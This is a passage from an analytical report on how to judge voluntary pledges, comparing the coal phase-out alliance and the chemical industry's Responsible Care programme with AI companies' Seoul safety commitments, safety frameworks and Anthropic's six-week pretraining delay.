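Comparing members with non-members gives the pledge's effect only if members would otherwise have behaved like non-members, which is unlikely because countries choose whether to join. Suppose a country with old coal plants and flat demand for electricity would have cut coal's share by 1.2 percentage points a year without any pledge. It joins and cuts the share by 1.4 points a year. Its neighbour, with new plants and fast-growing demand, stays out and cuts its share by 0.3 points a year. The pledge added 0.2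 points a year, but the difference between the two countries is 1.1.

### How much earlier the coal plants will close

Jewell and colleagues avoided this problem by basing the counterfactual on the age of members' own power stations. Every coal plant closes eventually, so a promise to close one reduces emissions only if the promised date comes before the plant would have shut anyway. Their calculation had five steps:

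1. They listed the coal plants operating in each member country, state or province, with their capacity and their age in 2019.
2. They estimated when each plant would close without a pledge, using the ages at which plants in the same country had closed since 2000.
3. They used the pledged date instead wherever it came first.
4. They worked out how much electricity each plant would have generated between the two dates, based on its capacity and how heavily the country used its coal plants.
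5. They converted that electricity into carbon dioxide, allowing for the plant's efficiency and type of coal, and added up the results from 2019 to 2050.

For example, a one-gigawatt plant that runs half the time generates about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. If it closes ten years early because of the pledge, and would have emitted about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the pledge avoids roughly 44 million tonnes. A plant that would have closed before the pledged date anyway counts as zero.

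The second step needed an adjustment for plants already older than the average closing age. Jewell and colleagues assumed that closing ages follow a bell curve and estimated when such a plant would close from the part of the curve beyond its current age. In their example, plants close at 40 on average, and a plant that opened in 1972 is still running in 2019, at age 47. They would expect it to close in about 2023.

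On these assumptions, the pledges would close 46% of members' coal capacity early, or 2% of the world's. They would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. Existing coal plants worldwide were on course to emit about 242 billion tonnes over the rest of their lives, roughly 150 times as much.

Both figures depend on how long coal plants normally last. If plants last longer, the same pledged date brings a plant's closure forward by more years, but all the plants without a pledge also emit more.

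| Assumed average lifetime | Avoided by the pledges (billion tonnes) | Expected from existing plants worldwide (billion tonnes) | Expected ÷ avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.1 | 66 | Several hundred |
| 30 years | 0.5 | 128 | About 260 |
| 40 years | 1.2 | 206 | About 170 |
| Each country's own average | 1.6 | 242 | About 150 |
| 50 years | 2.6 | 296 | About 110 |
| 60 years | 4.5 | 390 | About 90 |

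The main estimate also assumes that members replace coal with sources that emit almost nothing, or use less electricity. If they burned natural gas instead, the saving would halve to 0.8 billion tonnes. Varying the plants' efficiency and hours of use by 10% changes the estimate by only about 0.3 billion tonnes. Even with the plant lifetime in the table that gives the largest saving, the pledges avoid little more than 1% of what existing plants would otherwise emit.

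The calculation covers the members of early 2019, before Germany, the United States and South Korea joined, and assumes that they all keep their promises. It measures the effect of national promises to end coal rather than the effect of the alliance. It counts in full the early closures of several members that had planned to give up coal before the alliance existed, as well as closures that a carbon tax or cheaper alternatives would have caused. For these reasons, 1.6 billion tonnes probably overstates what the alliance itself achieved with those members' existing plants.

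The estimate of the pledge's effect could also be too low, because it omits any new coal plants that members cancelled as a result of their promise. Jewell and colleagues could not find reliable data on such cancellations, but they doubted there were many, since most members had built few coal plants in the previous two decades.

### Old British plants and new Dutch ones

The United Kingdom and the Netherlands illustrate how much the age of the plants matters.

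| | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Coal capacity in 2019 | 15.3 gigawatts | 4.8 gigawatts |
| Average age of plants in 2019 | 47 years | 10 years |
| Pledged closing date | 2025 | 2030 |
| Average age at that date | 53 years | 21 years |
| Usual lifetime in the country | 44 years | 36 years |
| Emissions avoided by 2050 | 45 million tonnes | 375 million tonnes |

The UK's pledge covers three times as much coal capacity as the Dutch pledge, but the Dutch pledge avoids eight times as much carbon dioxide. British plants would on average be nine years past the usual closing age by the pledged date, while the Netherlands promised to close three plants that had opened only in 2015.

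The British result is sensitive to the assumed plant lifetime. If plants in both countries would otherwise have run for 60 years, the UK's pledge would avoid 620 million tonnes and the Dutch one 520 million. But British plants had been closing at an average age of 44, so assuming 60 years would need a good justification.

### Which countries join

Jewell and colleagues also tested which characteristics are associated with membership. They studied 68 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal, 14 of them members, using logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome varies with several factors.

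Countries were more likely to be members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance if they were richer, relied less on coal, and had a more transparent and less corrupt government. Members got an average of 15% of their electricity from coal, compared with 50% for the 18 largest coal users. On a Freedom House score of government transparency and corruption, which runs from 0 to 12, members averaged 11.0 and the large users 7.1. Members were also about twice as rich per person, and their electricity demand had grown by 1.5% in ten years, compared with 39% in the large users.

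The simplest equation that fitted the data well used only two factors:

log-odds of membership = −10.49 − 9.24 × coal's share of electricity + 1.17 × government score

The odds are the chance of being a member divided by the chance of not being one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A country with the average member's figures has a 73% chance of belonging to the alliance, while one with the average large user's figures has about a 0.1% chance. The equation put 65 of the 68 countries on the correct side of 50%, but the researchers had fitted it to those same countries.

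Later events provide a fairer test of the equation. Of the 18 largest coal users, it gave only Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia more than a 5% chance of being members. Spain, Germany and the United States have since joined, but Japan and Australia have not. South Korea has also joined, although the equation gave it less than a 5% chance.

Jewell and colleagues concluded that the cost of giving up coal, and a country's ability to bear it, explain membership better than any benefit of belonging. A regression cannot prove that these characteristics cause countries to join. But a rich, well-run country that uses little coal could easily give it up without joining the alliance, so its progress is weak evidence that the alliance works.

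### Larger estimates of what the alliance could do

Later studies give much larger numbers. Hoppe and Scheewel cite a 2024 estimate by Kuramochi and colleagues that an early coal phase-out would save 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2030 if all signatories carried it out, and 3.8 billion if every country did. Roelfsema and colleagues (2026) put the saving at 2.3 billion tonnes a year for signatories and 2.9 billion for the world.

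The 1.4 billion tonnes is for one year, while the 1.6 billion from Jewell and colleagues is a total for three decades. They calculated that the pledges would cut coal power by 94 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, equivalent to about 0.09 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The newer annual estimate is therefore about 15 times as large.

The estimates differ partly because the alliance has gained several large coal users since 2019, and partly because the studies measure different things. Kuramochi and colleagues estimate the effect of a phase-out fast enough to fit a net-zero target, whereas Jewell and colleagues use the dates that governments had actually set. Roelfsema and colleagues measure savings against current policies and combine several energy initiatives from two UN climate summits, so their total includes savings from initiatives other than the coal alliance.

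Muttitt and colleagues (2023) find that total emissions up to 2045 rise if coal declines only as fast as the alliance's original timetable requires, with poorer countries finishing in 2050. That rise can only be relative to a path on which coal declines faster, so the result is a criticism of the old timetable and provides little evidence about what would happen without the alliance.

Hoppe and Scheewel accept that the early effect is small and that the potential is large if participation becomes global. An organiser who presents that potential as an achievement assumes that every signatory, including the United States, will keep its pledge and that none would have acted without joining.

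### Germany and Morocco

Case studies can separate the effect of a national phase-out from the effect of joining the alliance. In January 2019, a German commission of politicians, companies, unions and campaigners proposed ending coal power by 2038. Germany joined the alliance that September and put the 2038 date into law in 2020. According to Hoppe and Scheewel, Germany made this decision mainly through domestic politics, and membership did not bring the date forward, even though the alliance's deadline for Germany is 2030. In 2021, a new government wanted to move the date to 2030 but did not do so.

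Jewell and colleagues estimated that the German phase-out itself would avoid between 0.6 and 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, depending on the final date and how much gas replaced the coal. The upper figure is as much as all the alliance's early-2019 members combined. The first plants to close would be about 41 years old, the usual retirement age, or older, but the last third would be only 30 on average in 2038. The commission recommended €40 billion for the affected regions, which suggests that the promise was expensive. Crediting the alliance with the avoided emissions would still be a mistake.

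Morocco is the best evidence that joining changed a member's plans. When it joined in December 2023, it got more than 60% of its electricity from coal and had no date for ending it. Two years later it committed to a date of 2040 if it received enough foreign support. Hoppe and Scheewel judge that joining "likely prompted" this date, and report that experts directly attribute it to Morocco's membership.

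The order of events fits that account, and Morocco relies far more on coal than a typical member, so selection is a less convincing explanation. But the evidence for the alliance's influence is expert opinion, and the result so far is a conditional date. Morocco has also stopped planning new coal plants, but it promised to do so in 2021, before it joined.

### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

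An AI developer has no equivalent of a power station's usual lifetime. The closest substitute is the date it first published a safety framework, which can at least be compared with the dates of the Seoul commitments.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks and that the commitments drew on all three. The commitments therefore cannot have caused these companies to publish those frameworks, just as the alliance cannot have caused its British founders to choose 2025 as their date for phasing out coal.

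The Seoul commitments might have led these companies to improve their existing frameworks. Anthropic published a second version of its framework in October 2024, and Google updated its framework around the Paris summit in February 2025. But METR's *Published company policies* lists seven more versions of Anthropic's framework since then, so a revision between the Seoul and Paris summits was not unusual.

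The evidence that the pledge had an effect is better for Amazon, G42 (a company in the United Arab Emirates), Meta, Microsoft and xAI. All five published their first frameworks around the Paris deadline, which would be very unlikely if each had been following its own schedule.

The timing of companies' first frameworks also suggests that the deadline mattered. They clustered around the deadline and then stopped appearing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) puts the number of companies with frameworks at twelve by March 2025, and it was still twelve that December.

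Other signatories are harder to place:

- **Naver:** The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates its framework to 2024 without a month, so it could have come before or after the company signed.
- **Magic and Nvidia:** The British government added the later signatories to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. A company that signs so late may do so because its framework is already written or nearly finished, which would be selection.
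- **IBM:** According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it summarised the practices it already had and published no framework for severe risks.

Judging by the timing, the deadline probably affected when companies published, but they might have published eventually without it. Three leading competitors already had frameworks, the EU was drafting its code, and models were becoming more capable, all of which gave the others reasons to publish their own. The summit was also a good opportunity for publicity.

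One way to measure the effect is by how much earlier the frameworks appeared, as Jewell and colleagues did with plant closures. California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026. If Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would otherwise have waited until the law required them to publish, the Seoul deadline brought their frameworks forward by about eleven months each.

That estimate could be too high, since some of the companies might have published in mid-2025 without any pledge. It could also be too low. The law requires a kind of document that companies had already shown they could produce, and if the voluntary frameworks made the law easier to pass, the Seoul commitments may also deserve some credit for the frameworks that exist now.

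#### Comparing signatories with other developers

Simply comparing signatories with non-signatories overstates the effect of the Seoul commitments. Twelve of the 20 signatories appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks, and none of the five Chinese developers that didn't sign is on it. But a company that doesn't want to publish a framework has an obvious reason not to sign a promise to publish one.

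The non-signatories are also all Chinese, while most signatories are not. Three Chinese companies did sign (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), but none of them is on METR's list either, although the Future of Life Institute disagrees about Zhipu. METR's list therefore provides no evidence that signing made a difference among Chinese developers. Eight companies are too few to settle the question, but the apparent advantage of signatories depends on comparing companies in different countries.

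Even if a company wrote its framework because of the pledge, the framework may not have changed how the company behaves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide. Nobody can tell which decisions a framework changed if it allows almost any decision.

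### What the chemical industry's pledge changed

Better data on conduct exist for older industries. The closest precedent is Responsible Care, which the main trade association of American chemical companies created in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, partly because a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which covered more than 100 management practices.

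The programme resembled the Seoul commitments in important ways. It told companies which procedures to have but let them choose their own targets. Companies assessed their own progress, and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. American plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were, then compared each plant's releases with the normal level for its size and line of business.

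Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The coal alliance, by contrast, attracted members with less to give up. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain, because membership offered advice on cutting pollution and some protection if they faced a lawsuit or a campaign. Selection can therefore favour either cleaner or dirtier parties, so a reviewer has to check which kind joined.

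Toxic releases from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a report on members alone could have presented Responsible Care as a success. But members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this test was weak because few companies had joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

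#### Later studies of the same programme

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that which companies choose to join could distort the result in either direction. The programme will look less effective than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, and more effective than it is if companies join that were going to cut pollution anyway.

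The researchers needed a factor that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied, so they used conditions at the company's other plants. For example, pressure from regulators on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, including its plant in Louisiana, without giving the Louisiana plant any other reason to pollute less. This approach works only if better methods in New Jersey don't spread to Louisiana, an assumption they tested statistically.

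A study of 2,735 plants, using data up to 2001, found no reduction in pollution from membership. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants released 7–9% more toxic air pollution for their size than comparable plants outside the programme. The study supports King and Lenox's main conclusion and uses a better method.

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they used a different method, pairing members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

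The difference may arise because an accident damages a company's own plant and injures its own staff, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies may use shared advice when it also protects them. If so, an AI pledge would do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of a model, than harms mainly to other people.

Responsible Care may also have helped its members by protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the programme began. A pledge with this effect can be worth signing even if nobody's conduct improves.

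#### Whether outside checks helped

King and Lenox thought that the programme might need informed outsiders to check on members and penalise them. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which let later researchers test the effect of outside checks, though not of penalties. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

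Certification may have had a modest benefit that was too small to detect. Still, these results are a reason for caution about the White House Accord, whose main advantage over the Seoul commitments is its outside auditors. Confirming that a company has the right procedures may not make the company any safer.

Nuclear power gives more reason for optimism. Simpson, Ortega and Trager argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that industry bodies were key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation. King and Lenox also discuss the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which other researchers credit with reducing the risk of accidents. Its few members faced limited competition, and a government regulator could shut down a plant if the institute's warnings failed. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they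 compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable powers over them.

The nuclear programme's success is also harder to verify. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The main evidence is then before-and-after figures, which can mislead. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a dispute over 33/50, a voluntary US government programme to reduce toxic releases. One study found large reductions among participants, but another argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for unrelated changes over time.

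The Seoul commitments have the same difficulty, because every leading Western developer signed them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, so they are possible comparisons, though they differ from the signatories in other ways. Reviewers could also record what safety teams, outside assessments and board committees each of the Accord's six signatories had before 29 September 2026. Without that record, it will be hard to tell in 2027 which arrangements are new and which the companies have just renamed.

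## Tracing what happens outside the pledge's reach

Limiting an activity in one place can increase it elsewhere. For coal, this leakage works mainly through the price. When members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance close plants, they buy less coal, so mines have to lower their prices to sell what they produce. Cheaper coal then attracts buyers who would otherwise have used another fuel or less energy.

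The leakage rate is the extra amount that others burn divided by the amount that members give up:

net reduction = members' reduction × (1 − leakage rate)

If members burn 100 million fewer tonnes of coal and others respond by burning 30 million more, the leakage rate is 30% and the net reduction is 70 million tonnes. If the rate is above 100%, the pledge increases total coal use.

### Linking an energy model to a model of membership

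Bi and colleagues estimated leakage from the alliance by linking two computer models. REMIND simulates the world's energy system up to 2100 and calculates which fuels and technologies would give each region the highest economic welfare. COALogit estimates each country's chance of joining the alliance from its income per person and coal's share of its electricity.

Each model needs the other's results. Phase-outs change how much coal other countries use, which in turn changes how likely those countries are to join. One simulation therefore alternates between the two:

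1. REMIND runs with existing policies and no coal pledges, as a reference.
2. It runs again with the alliance's actual members giving up coal power.
3. COALogit takes the coal shares for 2025 from that run and adds every OECD country with at least a 50% chance of joining.
4. REMIND runs with those countries ending coal power by 2030.
5. COALogit repeats the exercise for the rest of the world in 2045, and REMIND runs a last time with the new members ending coal power by 2050, the alliance's deadline at the time.

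Comparing the last run with the reference gives the pledge's effect, including any leakage.

The two main scenarios differ in how much coal capacity the world has in 2025, after the Covid-19 pandemic. China later joins the alliance in the scenario with 1,850 gigawatts but stays out in the one with 2,320 gigawatts.

| | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Members' share of the world's coal power in 2020 | 82% | 36% |
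| Members' cut in their own coal power, 2020–2100 | 38% | 24% |
| Coal leakage rate | 54% | 61% |
| Carbon leakage rate (emissions from all fuels) | 54% | 76% |

Each unit of coal that members phased out led to 0.54 units burned elsewhere if China joined and 0.61 if it did not. China's absence had a much larger effect on the phase-out itself, which shrank by 80%.

### Most of the leakage stayed in member countries

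Between 85% and 90% of the coal leakage took place inside member countries, in industry and fuel production, rather than abroad. The alliance's declaration covers only electricity, so a government can close its last coal power station and keep its promise while its factories burn more coal.

These percentages imply that other countries used only about 5 to 9 more units of coal for every 100 that members gave up. Non-members burned slightly less coal for power but used more in industry and to make liquid fuels.

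Bi and colleagues give two causes. Members' own factories and fuel producers can buy the cheaper coal, just as foreign ones can. Replacing coal plants also makes electricity systems more expensive for a while, which slows the switch to electric vehicles and electric industrial equipment. Vehicles that would have run on electricity keep using liquid fuel, some of it made from coal.

In a small coalition, the second effect can outweigh the benefit. Carbon leakage reached 237% when only the members of July 2021 and the countries most likely to follow them took part, partly because such a small coalition avoided few emissions. The 54% rate therefore shouldn't be applied to today's alliance, whose members produce 11% of the world's coal power, not 82%.

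### What would change the coal result

The simulation assumes that every member meets its deadline and that governments otherwise stop strengthening their climate policies. Under those conditions, coal becomes the cheapest source of much transport fuel and industrial heat. Electricity accounted for about 60% of coal use in 2015 but only 16% for the rest of the century in the simulation's reference case. If electric cars spread quickly whatever the alliance does, leakage into fuel production should be much smaller.

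Other researchers have criticised models of this kind for relying too heavily on coal. Bi and colleagues consider the leakage a real risk and reply that the same critics found REMIND the quickest to phase out coal.

In regions that contain both members and non-members, the simulation caps the rise in non-members' coal power at 50%. The cap could hide some leakage abroad, but it probably had little effect, since non-members' coal power fell.

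The result changes most if the pledge covers all coal. Carbon leakage then drops to 20% if China joins and 29% if it doesn't. Even the least effective version of this broader pledge cut more coal than an electricity-only pledge joined by nearly every country. Bi and colleagues conclude that the alliance should prioritize covering more sectors over recruiting more countries. They also suggest limits on mining or exports, which would counteract the fall in price.

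The comparison probably makes the broader pledge look better than it should, because it assumes nearly the same countries would sign either pledge. A government that can do without coal power may not be willing to give up coal in its steelworks.

### Whether customers, staff and investors leave careful developers

One developer's restraint can affect other developers in several ways, although AI has no single price that transmits the effect. Customers may buy a rival's model if a developer releases its own late. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models may change employers, and investors may move their money. Computing power is the closest counterpart to coal, because a rival can rent the chips that a slower developer leaves free.

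The best recent evidence concerns investors. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. It had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors who expected restraint to weaken the company's position could easily sell, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, put the rise at about 8% in early trading.

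One morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares were new and volatile, and had fallen below their issue price the week before. Investors may also have thought the delay too short to matter, in which case we can infer little about how they would react to a longer one.

The main evidence on staff comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and it counts against leakage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the company's recruits chose it for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, and there seems to be no independent count of researchers who moved for such reasons. He also accepts that commercial competition can make companies less cautious, and says Anthropic has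 at times given up revenue or much of its lead.

Public evidence on customers is even weaker. A reviewer would need to find a release that a developer had delayed for safety reasons and check whether its customers switched to a rival during the delay. A fall in a careful developer's sales would not be enough to show that its caution drove customers away, since customers also leave when a rival's model is better or cheaper.

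### Rules that depend on what rivals do

A careless developer outside a pledge can also affect it by giving signatories a reason to loosen their own rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have safety frameworks that take rivals' conduct into account.

| Framework | What rivals do | What follows for the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Release a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust the safeguards it requires |
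| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | Make similarly capable models available with few safeguards | It considers the extra risk from its own release probably low |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Pass a capability threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Continue without strong protections while others pause | It separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |

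OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. The company must confirm the rival's release, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective than the other AI developer". This condition prevents OpenAI from dropping to the rival's level, but it allows a large drop if the rival has almost no safeguards. Version 2 was still OpenAI's current framework in December 2025, according to METR.

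Anthropic's earlier promise to keep its own risks low whatever competitors did was less absolute than it sounded, because a footnote in version 2.2 of its policy allowed an exception. If the company used the exception, it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 version made rivals' conduct part of the policy's main structure.

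Such clauses are easier to justify for help with weapons than for loss of control, because an attacker can get that help from the least protected model.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is the clearest example of a signatory changing its rules and citing competition as a reason. But some of the competitors that worry Anthropic, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, also signed the Seoul commitments. Getting every developer to sign would therefore not have removed the pressure unless the signatories trusted one another to keep their word.

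### Work that continues inside the company

The coal simulation suggests looking for ways signatories themselves can shift activity to something the pledge does not restrict. For AI, the most important candidate is using unreleased models inside the company, especially to develop the next model.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A pledge that dealt only with public releases would not cover a developer's use of AI to speed up its own work.

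The Seoul commitments cover development as well as release, but the frameworks of Amazon, Naver and xAI include conditions for halting deployment but not development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of capability needs security controls during development and full safeguards before deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's other risks during development only if the model reaches the "Critical" level.

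These gaps in coverage become leakage only if a restriction increases the uncovered activity. That could happen if a developer held back a release and gave its researchers the computing power it had set aside for customers. There seem to be no published figures on whether any developer has done this.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model offers a test of what one developer can achieve by slowing down. The company announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

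*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He argued that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different result. It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its modelling slightly underestimates the effect.

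#### How six weeks become three days

The forecasters' model tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate the effective compute needed to automate programming by starting with how many times faster engineers at leading companies already work with AI. They assume that the part of this multiple above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next doubling takes them to 2 times and the one after to 3 times.

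Delaying one training run does little in such a model because research and development continue. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they have, and the run that starts in January can presumably use whatever they learn. The company mainly loses six weeks of the extra help the new model would have given its researchers. Losing 2 to 3 days out of 42 is equivalent to research running about 5–7% slower during the delay.

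Repeated waits have a larger modelled effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive under such waits.

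| Restraint | Analysis | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
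| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

The waits have more effect because they apply to every new model, so the lost time adds up. The total is still much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing the industry, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

The two analyses rest on the same model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. The forecasts behind them are also unstable. In August 2026 the most bullish forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, after METR estimated Anthropic's progress, all the forecasters thought this likely in 2027. The conclusion that the delay was much shorter than six weeks is therefore more reliable than the estimate of 2 to 3 days.

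#### Replies to the delay

Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that Anthropic had given up anything by pausing. One suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. A third pointed to steps that would mean giving up more, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what training Anthropic had scheduled before the pause.

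Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a cliff. Lifland was more positive, partly because the wait gives the company practice at slowing down, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

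The number of days lost is also an incomplete measure of the delay's value, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to be better prepared when training began. If its security in January can stop a theft that would have succeeded in November, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. An outside assessment of that security would be better evidence than any forecast of dates.

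It is too early to know whether rivals have used the six weeks to get ahead. In the first public response, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A change in OpenAI's training schedule would be more informative. The modelled effect is small even without such a reaction, because Anthropic is continuing its own research. As with coal, most of the activity that offsets the restraint takes place within the party that promised it.

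### Safety methods that outsiders can copy

A pledge can also make companies that didn't sign it safer. If a signatory publishes its research into better safeguards, those companies can copy the results at little cost. Amodei relies on this when he argues that careful companies can start a "race to the top".

The use of outside assessors may be an example. In September 2026, Amodei called for evaluators with nearly the same access as employees and committed Anthropic to working with them. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments in November. This order fits Amodei's account, but a request for outside auditors in the White House Accord had meanwhile given OpenAI another reason to act. OpenAI has also signed the main Western pledges, so its decision is weak evidence of whether non-signatories copy.

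The Chinese commitments are better evidence that practices spread beyond a pledge, because almost none of the companies that signed them had signed in Seoul. But the promise to halt, the part most likely to cost a developer money, does not seem to have spread with the rest. Outsiders may copy a pledge's procedures more readily than its limits, because testing a model costs much less than abandoning it.

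Even a cheap method may go unused if it slows a model down or makes it refuse paying customers. In the coal simulation, when China joined, members built so much wind and solar power that the technology became cheaper for everyone, yet its use in non-member countries rose by less than 1%. Publishing a safety method likewise removes only the cost of inventing it. A careful company has more influence over its rivals when it leads the field, but Amodei acknowledges that staying in the lead speeds up the whole race.

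## Judging whether a partial pledge draws in the largest

A pledge that starts without the largest parties can still succeed if it brings them in later. New members alone don't prove that this is happening. They may have already planned to do what the pledge requires, or the organisers may have weakened the requirements to attract them.

Some researchers think a few early movers make it easier for everyone else to follow. Others think outsiders will enjoy the benefits without joining, unless they lose something by staying out.

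### How a few members could bring in the rest

Economists usually explain weak climate policy by free riding, or benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, argues that the harder problem is to start cooperating and then expand the group. If enough countries go first, they change the costs and benefits for those that follow, so an institution can be useful even if it doesn't punish anyone.

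The argument relies on three features of climate policy that Global Tipping Points' *International climate governance and the diffusion of political change* (2023) describes. A country that cuts its emissions gets some of the benefit itself. Some countries care more about the problem than others, so they will act even if the rest do not. Each effort also makes later ones cheaper or more rewarding.

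In an invented example of how these features could work together, five countries are deciding whether to give up coal. The net cost to a country is what it loses by giving up coal minus what it gains, for instance from cleaner air. Each country that gives up coal lowers the net cost for the others by 1, perhaps by creating a bigger market for solar panels.

| Country | Net cost if it acts alone | Saving from earlier countries | Net cost when its turn comes | Joins? |
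|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | Yes |
| D | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Yes |
| E | 8 | 4 | 4 | No |

Only A would have given up coal alone, but four countries end up doing so. Nobody would follow A, however, if B's net cost were 1.5 instead of 0.5. The others' example halves E's cost but doesn't persuade it, so the pledge would still leave out the largest coal user if that were E.

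Reputation may matter as well as cost. Political scientists who study international norms expect the first members to be countries that see themselves as climate leaders and have little coal to give up. They expect pressure on the others to grow as more join, until many follow in quick succession. On this view, it is normal for an alliance to start with Niue and Belgium. But they also expect countries with powerful fossil fuel industries to hold out longest.

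Attitudes to fossil fuels have changed since the alliance began. Van Asselt and Green (2023) note in *COP26 and the dynamics of anti‐fossil fuel norms* that UN climate talks had largely avoided the subject until the 2021 Glasgow conference, where it featured prominently. The alliance was one of several possible influences on that change.

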